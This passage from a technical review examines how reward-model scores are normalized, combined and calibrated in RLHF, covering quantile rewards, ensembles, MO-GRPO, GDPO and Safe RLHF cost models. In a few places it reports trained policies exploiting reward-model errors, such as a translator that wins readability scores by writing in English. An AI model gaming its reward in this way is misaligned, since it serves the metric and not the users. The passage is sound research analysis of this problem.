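| Treatment of ties | Reward for failing | Reward for passing | Gap if p = 1% | Gap if p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
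| As losses | 0 | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| As half a win | (1 − p)/2 | 1 − p/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As wins | 1 − p | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so the gap between the rewards for success and failure is the same on every pass/fail prompt. QRPO counts a tie as a full win. On a hard problem where 99% of the reference policy's programs fail, QRPO would give another failure a reward of 0.99 and a success a reward of 1, so training would only weakly favor the success.

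Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre derive a separate normalizing constant for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, but this doesn't change the gap. In their programming experiments, they treat the reward, the share of tests passed, as continuous. *Controlling Sharpening* uses the same kind of reward, counts ties as wins, and acknowledges that its formula is an approximation when scores are tied.

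### Do quantile rewards train better policies?

To check how much score distributions vary, Balashankar and colleagues first scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, then plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from the straight line that uniform scores would produce, and how far differed between prompts. They call this deviation miscalibration, although Bradley–Terry training isn't designed to produce uniform scores.

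They then used PPO to train PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries of Reddit posts. A larger model trained on the same preference data served as the judge. At a given divergence, the quantile reward led to higher win rates than raw scores and several other methods on the first two tasks, and matched the best of them on summaries. It performed about as well as GRPO, which needs new groups of responses throughout training. A quantile reward maximizes win rate, so this test favors the method. However, the policy trained on quantiles also had higher average scores from the judge on helpfulness, and those scores reflect the size of improvements.

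In another experiment, Balashankar and colleagues added a telltale phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones. But they also prove that calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so converting one model's scores to quantiles can't correct its mistaken choices. The advantage must have another cause, such as differences in how they trained the two reward models.

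Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that corrects for length) and REBEL. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-probability ratios to the difference between their raw scores, which removes each prompt's offset but not its scale. They trained 225 models with each algorithm and chose the best on validation data. The first four rows show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last shows the average share of tests passed.

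| Starting model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode programming | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO beat REBEL in every row, by 3.7 to 10.3 percentage points. Putting prompts on the same scale may have contributed, but QRPO also learns from single responses instead of pairs. Training REBEL on differences between quantiles would separate the effects of the two changes.

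A common distribution also means that a single curved function of the quantile has the same effect on every prompt. *InfAlign* and *Controlling Sharpening* both use such functions to make training seek or avoid risk. The programming experiments in *Controlling Sharpening* compare several of these functions but apply them all to quantiles, so the experiments don't test whether quantiles work better than raw scores.

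### The cost of equal scales

The quantile reward has the same range on a prompt whose responses are about equally good as on one whose responses differ greatly. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on two prompts, while response quality has a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0.1 on the second. About 96% of the variance in the second prompt's scores is then error. The second prompt accounts for 6% of the optimal policy's total divergence with raw scores but 50% with quantiles, and nearly all of that 50% comes from favoring responses that the reward model overrates by chance.

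Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on why the spreads differ. The table gives the total gain in quality over the two prompts for this case and for the earlier one, in which quality varies equally on both prompts but the prompt scales are 1 and 3. In each case, β is set to give a total divergence of 0.96 nats.

| Reason for the different spreads | Raw scores | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt scales of 1 and 3, no errors | 1.75 | 1.87 |
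| Real differences in quality, plus errors | 2.61 | 1.83 |

Quantiles do better if the differences in spread are an artifact and much worse if they are real.

Quantiles also discard the size of reward gaps within a prompt. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers to a medical question are dangerous and the rest are fine. The dangerous answers have quantiles between 0 and 0.01, and the worst of the fine answers is just above them. With β = 0.25, the optimal policy still gives a dangerous answer about once in 1,300 responses, however low the reward model scores it. Any reward between 0 and 1 has a similar problem, because it can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β), about 55 here.

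Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a good reward needs margin awareness, meaning that reward differences should be proportional to differences in quality, and that counting a response's wins provides this. But the best response always has one more win than the second best, whether it is slightly or far better.

### Was the size ever known?

Defenders of quantiles can reply that the labels never contained the information that quantiles discard. A large spread may just mean that annotators found the prompt easy to judge. Balashankar and colleagues defend calibration on the related ground that the reward model only has to order the responses correctly.

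This reply is right about comparing quality between prompts. But within a prompt, labels can determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps between responses and how consistently people prefer one response to another, and quantiles discard both.

The second loss matters most on prompts where people can barely tell the responses apart. If annotators prefer the best response to the worst only 51% of the time, the fitted scores span 0.04. Win probabilities against any of these responses then stay between 0.49 and 0.51, so training on them hardly changes the policy. Quantiles still run from 0 to 1, so training on them pushes the policy toward higher-scored responses as strongly as it would on a prompt where annotators always agree.

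## How are several reward models aligned before they are combined?

Developers often score each response with more than one reward model. Some train several models on the same data (an ensemble) so that one model's mistakes matter less. Others train separate models for separate qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases they must combine the scores into one reward, even though each model has its own offset and scale on every prompt. With some ways of combining the scores, the offsets can determine which response to a prompt gets the highest reward.

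### Ensembles

Suppose one reward model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0, while a second model scores A at 0 and B at 0.5. A cautious developer might use the lower of the two scores as the reward, so that a response does well only if both models rate it highly. But the labels don't determine the second model's offset, so its scores could just as well be 10 higher or 10 lower.

| Second model's scores for A and B | Minimum for A and B | Mean for A and B |
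|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| 10 and 10.5 | 1 and 0 | 5.5 and 5.25 |
| −10 and −9.5 | −10 and −9.5 | −4.5 and −4.75 |

The minimum is equal for A and B in the first row, higher for A in the second and higher for B in the third. The mean is 0.25 higher for A in every row, because an offset in one model adds the same amount to both responses' means.

When the offsets are far apart, the minimum is the score of the model with the lowest offset, so the other model no longer protects against its errors. With three such models, the median is the score of the one with the middle offset. Another conservative rule subtracts the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean, which for two models equals the minimum. A critic or baseline can't fix this, because it shifts the combined rewards of all responses equally and leaves their order unchanged.

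Offsets can differ a lot even between models trained the same way, as Huang and colleagues found with four random seeds. Subtracting a constant from each model's scores would not remove differences that vary by prompt.

### Centering each training pair

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum and median are meaningless if the models have different offsets. Their solution is the penalty described earlier, which gives each comparison the loss

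−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + η[r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l)]², with η = 0.01.

The penalty centers the scores of each pair of labeled responses on zero without shrinking the gap between them, so all the models share a zero point.

In the example, centering gives A and B scores of 0.5 and −0.5 from the first model and −0.25 and 0.25 from the second. The minimum is −0.25 for A and −0.5 for B, so A wins. A different shared zero point could reverse this. If we subtract each model's score for B, the minimum is −0.5 for A and 0 for B, so B wins. If we subtract each model's score for A instead, A wins. When a response is the zero point, the minimum measures the smallest improvement over it that any model predicts, which favors that response.

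Centering doesn't align the scales either. Suppose that for a response of quality u, one centered model outputs u and another outputs 3u. Their minimum is u when u is positive and 3u when u is negative. It ranks the responses correctly but penalizes bad ones three times as strongly as it rewards good ones.

The penalty also treats the average pair as equally good on every prompt, so pooled selection would lose any real differences in quality between prompts. Those differences could be kept by subtracting each model's average score for a prompt and adding back the average over all the models. The models would then have the same average score on each prompt, which need not be zero, but the labels don't guarantee that this average is right.

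### What the ensembles achieved

To get models with different errors, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Each ensemble combined five reward models, either all from different pretraining runs or all from the same one.

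The table shows results for the largest models. The reference policy generated 64 summaries or 32 helpful answers per prompt, and the ensemble selected the one it scored highest. A larger reward model then judged whether the selected response was better than one from the reference policy.

| Combination | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
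|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

A single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons on summaries and 77.9% on helpfulness. The mean, the only rule in the table unaffected by offsets, did best in every column. With the smallest models, the cautious rules were ahead on summaries by at most one percentage point. Eisenstein and colleagues don't report results without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage unaligned offsets would have done.

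Ensembles also reduced over-optimization in PPO. On helpfulness with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the larger model's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model. When training used the mean of five separately pretrained models, the score fell only from 1.75 to 1.22. But no combination rule helps when all members share an error. For example, about 8% of the helpfulness responses in the preference data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

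### Weighted sums and thresholds

Now suppose that one model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness. A weighted sum of their scores is as safe against offsets as the mean, but it is sensitive to scale. If the scores are aᵢ(x)uᵢ(x, y) + δᵢ(x) and the weights are wᵢ, the difference between two responses' rewards is

w₁a₁(x)Δu₁ + w₂a₂(x)Δu₂,

where Δuᵢ is the difference in quality i. The real weight on each quality is wᵢaᵢ(x), so the trade-off can change from one prompt to the next. Take a response that is 1 unit more helpful and 2 units less harmless than another. With equal weights and scales, the sum favors the safer response. On a prompt where the helpfulness scale is 3, the sum favors the more helpful response, although nobody decided that harm matters less there.

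Thresholds are sensitive to both offsets and scales. A rule that accepts responses with a harmlessness score of at least t accepts those with quality

u ≥ (t − δ(x)) / a(x).

With t = −1, a scale of 1 and no offset, this requires a quality of at least −1. An offset of 2 lowers the requirement to −3, while a scale of 3 with no offset raises it to −0.33. A constraint on the average harmlessness score over all prompts is less sensitive to offsets, since they shift the limit only by their average. But that average is unknown, so the developers still can't tell how strict a limit they have set.

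In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) used a piecewise rule to train Meta's chat models. A response received its safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it received its helpfulness score. Both scores had passed through the logistic function, so 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of −1.73. They then converted the selected scores back to raw values and whitened them.

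This rule can compare a safety score with a helpfulness score on the same prompt. Suppose an unsafe answer has a raw safety score of −2.2, which becomes its reward. If the helpfulness model has a low offset on this prompt, a safe answer might receive a helpfulness score of −3, and training would then favor the unsafe answer. Whitening the rewards with one mean and standard deviation can't change their order. Piecewise rules need scores with a fixed meaning. A cost model can learn such scores from labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe.

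### Requiring a response to be good on every property

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues extend their log-sigmoid reward to several properties. For each property i, they subtract the score of a reference response and add up the transformed differences:

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x)).

Each σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats the reference on property i, which is how the paper defines "good" on that property. If judgments of different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the response is good on all the properties, and the sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of that product. With β = 1, the optimal policy is the distribution we would get by sampling responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability equal to the product.

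They compare two responses to show how this differs from a raw sum. The first beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties. The second beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw score differences sum to 4.39 for both responses, so an excellent result on one property fully compensates for a mediocre one on the other. The probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward raises the first response's likelihood relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.8.

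The transformation gives less weight to properties on which a response already does well. The slope of log σ(z) is σ(−z), which is 0.95 for a response 3 points below the reference and 0.05 for one 3 points above it. This curve also makes the reference essential. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that applying the transformation to raw helpfulness scores, which sets the reference to zero on every prompt, did worse than using the raw scores. As with a single reward, differences in scale remain below the reference, so a reward model with a large scale has more influence there.

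The independence assumption can fail too. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each of two properties, the chance that it is good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%. The formula always gives 25%, because the separate reward models contain no information about how the two judgments are related.

The reference scores act as weights, because lowering the reference for one property makes it easier to beat, so training concentrates on the other. The 85th percentile mentioned earlier was the reference for helpfulness alone. For the combined objective, they used the reference policy's median on both properties when choosing the best of up to 191 samples. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, because the best weighted sum of raw rewards had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6.

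A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the reference policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, both when choosing among samples and in PPO. The method optimizes for this same criterion, so a user willing to trade some harmlessness for more helpfulness might rank the methods differently. Removing offsets can't explain the gain when choosing among samples, because an offset shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change which one has the highest raw sum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the transformed sum favoring responses that do well on both properties. In PPO, the raw sum also began to do worse at high divergence from the reference policy, which they attribute to the policy exploiting errors in the reward models.

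### Normalizing each reward separately

More recent methods remove the scales as well as the offsets. GRPO normally adds up a response's rewards and then normalizes the totals within each group of responses to a prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, reverse the order. They normalize each reward within the group and then add up the results:

A(x, y) = Σᵢ [rᵢ(x, y) − meanᵢ(x)] / stdᵢ(x).

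If each model's rewards are normalized separately within a prompt before they are summed, changing one model's offset or scale on that prompt leaves the advantage unchanged. Ordinary GRPO normalizes only the summed reward, so the reward with the largest spread has the most influence on the advantage. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. With separate normalization, both correlations are 0.71.

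Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' translations against the starting model's.

| | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
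| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO got high readability scores by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by writing in English. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were also in the wrong language, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a penalty for using the wrong language, GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Most of MO-GRPO's original advantage on that task therefore came from keeping the output in Chinese.

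Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalizing each reward with a single mean and standard deviation, estimated in advance from a separate translation dataset. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. The rewards needed comparable scales on average, but adjusting the scales for each prompt added little in this experiment. They warn that fixed statistics can make learning unstable when the data cover several domains.

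One test on general instructions combined a learned reward model with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's reward model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The MO-GRPO paper describes this as the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but the policy gained almost nothing from the reward model.

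Separate normalization can amplify noise, as quantile rewards can. Suppose a prompt asks for a recipe and all the responses are harmless. Their harmlessness scores might differ only because of the reward model's errors, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while their helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1. The harmlessness errors make up 0.25% of the variance in a plain sum, but half of it after separate normalization. The formula also weights all objectives equally, which Ichihara and colleagues say can be a problem when safety matters more than style or when one reward model is less reliable than another.

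### GDPO and the limits of weights

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate normalization, then normalizes the sums over the whole batch. Without the batch normalization, training sometimes failed to converge. The paper also points out that ordinary GRPO loses information. Suppose two responses are scored on two checks, and the first response passes neither. GRPO gives the second response an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one check or both. Separate normalization gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both.

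The table compares the methods on tool use, where the model had to call the right tools in the right format, and on mathematics, where it had to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens.

| Test and model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Correct tool-use format, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME answers over the length limit, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10.8% | 6.5% |
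| AIME accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| MATH accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The starting 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of the AIME problems but exceeded the length limit 91.5% of the time. GDPO thus shortened the model's answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lowered accuracy by several points. All of these rewards came from checks done by programs, so the results support normalizing different kinds of reward separately, but the experiments didn't test Bradley–Terry scores.

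Giving the rewards equal spreads did not make their weights reliable. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit about as often as before. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than correctness. Normalization may add to the problem. If a share p of a group's responses passes a check, the normalized gap between passing and failing is 1/√(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16 with eight correct answers and one overlong answer, the gap is 2 for correctness and 4.1 for length. With equal weights, exceeding the limit is then penalized about twice as heavily as answering incorrectly.

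Liu and colleagues got better results with a piecewise rule that gave the length reward only to correct answers. It raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The rule avoids the trouble with thresholds described above because "correct" means the same thing on every problem.

Yu and colleagues combine a similar rule with separate normalization in their system for choosing which language models to consult. Bonuses for qualities such as format and efficiency apply only if the answer is accurate enough. The average share of exactly correct answers fell from 48.1% to 43.0% without the separate normalization, and to 45.6% without the adjustments for differences between prompts and datasets, so balancing the components of the reward mattered more in this system.

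Other researchers soon adopted GDPO for tasks with several rewards. For example, *C-MORAL* (2026) applies it to molecule design, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) to question answering with a search engine, and *Decomposer* (2026) to turning music into programs.

### Learning only from clear improvements

Yamashita and colleagues' method, partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO), compares programs without adding up rewards. It ranks one program above another only if the first passes every test the second passes and at least one more. If each program passes a test that the other fails, the method leaves them unranked. It then trains the policy to increase the likelihood of rankings that agree with all of these pairwise preferences.

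An experiment tested POLPO on variations of FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, with 60 test inputs. The policy trained with POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 samples on average. GRPO, with the share of tests passed as its reward, reached that level in only seven of 15 runs, even with 512,000 samples.

The same rule could combine reward models, since offsets and positive scales never change which of two responses a model scores higher. In the ensemble example, the first model scores A higher and the second scores B higher, so the rule would rank neither response above the other. The rule leaves more pairs unranked as the number of models grows. If their scores are independent, two models agree on the better response in half of all pairs, but five models agree in only one pair in 16. The rule also ignores the size of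 each difference, so a tiny error in one model's scores can prevent a ranking even when all the other models score the same response much higher.

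## Can ratings, anchors or cross-prompt comparisons supply a common scale?

The methods discussed so far all start from scores that a reward model learned from same-prompt comparisons. Developers can also collect other kinds of judgments that help estimate prompt offsets or scales, but each kind depends on an assumption about how labelers judge different prompts.

| Data | What it can determine | Assumption |
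|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single responses | Offsets and scales | Each rating means the same quality on every prompt |
| Labels such as harmful or harmless | Offsets | Labelers draw the line at the same quality on every prompt |
| Comparisons between responses to different prompts | Offsets | Labelers apply one standard to both prompts, with equally noisy judgments |
| Judgments of which of two preferences is stronger | Scales | Labelers measure gaps in the same unit on every prompt |

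### Ratings

Suppose labelers give each response a rating z, and the reward model learns to minimize the squared error [r(x, y) − z]². Adding δ to all the scores on a prompt with n rated responses changes the total loss by

nδ² + 2δ Σ[r(x, y) − z].

If the scores for a prompt's n responses have the same average as the ratings, shifting every score by δ raises the squared-error loss by nδ². For example, if labelers give the two responses to prompt B ratings of 3 and 1, scores of 3 and 1 have a loss of 0, but scores of 7 and 5 have a loss of 32. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both pairs of scores.

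Regression learns the average rating, so the gap between two responses doesn't grow just because more annotators agree on which is better. In the earlier example, 99% of annotators prefer the correctly spelled answer about Kentucky's capital. If a quarter of them deduct one point for the typo, the gap in average ratings is about 0.25. On the medical prompt, suppose 20% of annotators notice the dangerous interaction and the rest choose at random, which gives the 60% agreement assumed earlier. If those who notice it deduct four points, the gap is 0.8. With ratings, the medical error therefore counts about three times as much as the typo, whereas with Bradley–Terry the typo counted eleven times as much as the medical error.

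But labelers may be more lenient on some prompts than on others. If a rating equals u(x, y) + b(x) plus random error, where b(x) is the leniency on prompt x, regression learns u(x, y) + b(x). The offset on each prompt then depends on the labelers' leniency instead of the network's initial state.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on the same prompts and responses. It started from *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset in which labelers rate responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The same labelers also recorded which of two responses they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Removing pairs with too much disagreement left 6,766 comparisons for training.

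The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the recorded preference. But the ratings were coarser than the preferences, since labelers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

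| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally useful for ranking responses to the same prompt, and combining them worked best. RewardBench, like other accuracy tests, can't measure whether the regression model's offsets were better. The combined method may also lose some of the offset information learned from ratings, because nothing in its final stage preserves it.

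### Satisfaction in real conversations

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, obtained ratings without hiring labelers. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots, and had a language model classify each user message as a reaction to the response before it. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They searched the neutral cases for implicit praise and removed the ones that still seemed neutral, which left 186,000 responses rated from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

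Their reward model uses ordinal regression. For each response, it predicts the probabilities that satisfaction is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the loss compares each prediction with the label. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. This score spaces the four levels equally, because each step up adds 1, although the training doesn't require equal spacing.

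The researchers also tested scores across conversations. They collected 948 held-out responses with positive or negative feedback and calculated how often a randomly chosen positive example outscored a randomly chosen negative one. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on preference pairs.

This test does depend on offsets, but it favors WildReward, which learned from the same kind of feedback on the same platform. WildReward's advantage could come from its data instead of its training method. A model could also do well by recognizing requests that usually leave users dissatisfied, without judging the response. To separate these explanations, one could train a Bradley–Terry model on pairs from different WildChat conversations, and another model that sees only the prompt.

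User satisfaction also differs from quality in ways that depend on the prompt. For example, people often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng, Qi and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints. Without the correction, their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tests where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

They then used WildReward to choose the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt for online DPO. The average benchmark score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM instead. Offsets can't affect those choices, so the improvement shows that WildReward ranks responses to the same prompt well. They did not use WildReward for reinforcement learning.

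### A labeled zero point

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), labelers compare two responses for harmlessness and also mark each one as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these labels, a cost model C(x, y) learns to give more harmful responses higher scores. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w C_w) − log σ(s_l C_l),

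where C_w is the cost of the more harmful response, C_l is the cost of the other one, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

An offset cancels from the first term but not from the other two. Dai and colleagues interpret those two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that is on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. This imaginary response connects all the prompts in the comparison graph. With those two terms alone, a response's best-fitting cost would be log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of labelers who call it unsafe. A cost of −3 would then mean that about 5% of labelers call the response unsafe, whatever the prompt.

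The zero point gives a safety constraint a fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues want the policy to maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every response, they require

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets a safety margin. Training adds the left-hand side to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ. This weight rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when it has room to spare.

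The labels fix the zero point but not the unit, because the size of a cost still reflects agreement among labelers rather than the severity of the harm. The unit matters because the constraint applies to the average cost, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies the constraint when d = 0.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) later used the same zero as the threshold above which responses count as harmful, and trained the policy with a leave-one-out baseline. The baseline removes offsets from the updates, but they remain in the policy's average cost, so a wrong offset could change whether the policy appears safe.

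*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparison term can give a harmless response a positive cost only because labelers compared it with an even safer one. It lists safe responses that Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.80 and 0.70, and proposes a classifier trained without comparisons. But the loss doesn't have this effect on a single pair whose scores can be adjusted freely. If both responses are safe and the safer one has a cost of −4, the loss is lowest when the other has a cost of −2. The errors could instead come from the network's shared weights, for example if it associates words such as "lock picking" with harm.

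Labels can also sort responses into more than two levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a probability for each point on a rating scale. With comparisons alone, training pushes the preferred response towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, even if both are good. Labelling each response good, normal or bad keeps it in the part of the scale that matches its label. For a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 68.5% without these labels and 68.9% with them, so adding them did not make the model worse at ranking responses.

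### Comparisons between prompts

Labelers could also compare a response to prompt A with a response to prompt B. Suppose same-prompt comparisons have produced scores of 2 and 1 on A and 7 and 5 on B, and 73% of labelers prefer A's best response to B's best. Under Bradley–Terry, A's best response should then score 1 higher than B's, so B's scores must fall by 6, to 1 and −1. One such comparison, with enough labels, determines how far to shift one prompt's scores relative to the other's. Connecting 33,000 prompts would take at least 32,999 such comparisons, and errors would accumulate along any long chain of them.

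This calculation assumes that judgments are equally noisy on both prompts. Suppose prompt A's responses have qualities of 0 and 2 with noise of size 1, while prompt B's have qualities of 0 and 6 with noise of size 3. The Bradley–Terry score gap is 2 on both prompts. If labelers judge the two weaker responses equally good, the shared scale will also rate the two better responses equally, although B's is better by 4. With the Gumbel noise used earlier, A's weaker response would beat B's only 43% of the time, despite their equal quality. Comparing the better responses as well would reveal the mismatch.

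Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, to improve label quality. In their model, a labeler picks the better response with probability σ(β|Δr|), where Δr is the true difference in reward and β measures the labeler's ability. Two responses to the same prompt often have similar rewards, so labelers make many mistakes. Rewards tend to differ more between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across prompts raises the expected share of correct labels if rewards on each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

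For Gaussian rewards with a variance of 1 on each prompt and β = 1, labelers get 67.5% of same-prompt comparisons right. If the prompts' average rewards also vary, with a variance of 3, labelers get 77.8% of cross-prompt comparisons right. But the proof assumes that rewards on different prompts already share a scale. It also assumes, without showing, that labelers can perceive differences between prompts as accurately as differences within them.

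The experiments used existing reward models as simulated annotators, with 40,000 labels in the main setup. For each test prompt, the trained reward models then selected the response they scored highest out of 500. Training on cross-prompt comparisons led to better selections than training on same-prompt comparisons on both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The benefit was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten samples.

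These results support using cross-prompt labels to learn rankings within prompts, but they don't test the offsets. The simulated annotators have their own offsets, so if they were trained on same-prompt comparisons, their labels may pass on arbitrary differences between prompts.

Researchers can also train a policy directly on cross-prompt data, but ordinary DPO doesn't work because the normalizing term log Z(x) no longer cancels. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) instead train on the joint probability of an instruction and its response. A joint distribution has a single normalizing constant, which cancels from every comparison. Their method's win rate was 5.2% higher than DPO's on summarization and 3.3% higher on open-ended dialogue. As with Sun and colleagues' results, better responses don't by themselves show that the model learned a common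 scale.

### Which preference is stronger?

None of these comparisons directly asks how large a difference is. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a labeler sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and decides which is stronger. Choosing A over B means that

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

Labelers can compare the strength of two preferences from different prompts. Each prompt's offset cancels from the reward gap between two responses to that prompt, so these judgments can't determine offsets, but they do restrict the relative sizes of gaps on different prompts. For example, a labeler who notices a dangerous drug interaction in a response to one prompt could say that avoiding it matters more than fixing a typo in a response to another, even if labelers agree more often about the typo.

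The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 decision-analysis method that builds numerical scales from judgments about differences in attractiveness. Chittepu and colleagues argue that such comparisons are more reliable than ratings, because people who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores.

Their loss for each judgment is −log σ(strong gap − weak gap). Training treats the weak gap as a constant because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They apply the loss to DPO and limit the weak gap to a fixed range because training was unstable without the limit.

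They tested this on UltraFeedback with Llama-3.2-3B and derived the judgments from differences between ratings by language models. The table shows results when they paired preferences at random, so nearly every judgment involved two prompts. The last column gives the correlation between the trained model's gaps and the rating differences on test data.

| Method | Win rate against ordinary DPO | Correlation of gaps |
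|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | 0.29 |
| DPO with rating differences as margins | 61.3% | 0.34 |
| DPO with judgments of strength | 62.4% | 0.36 |

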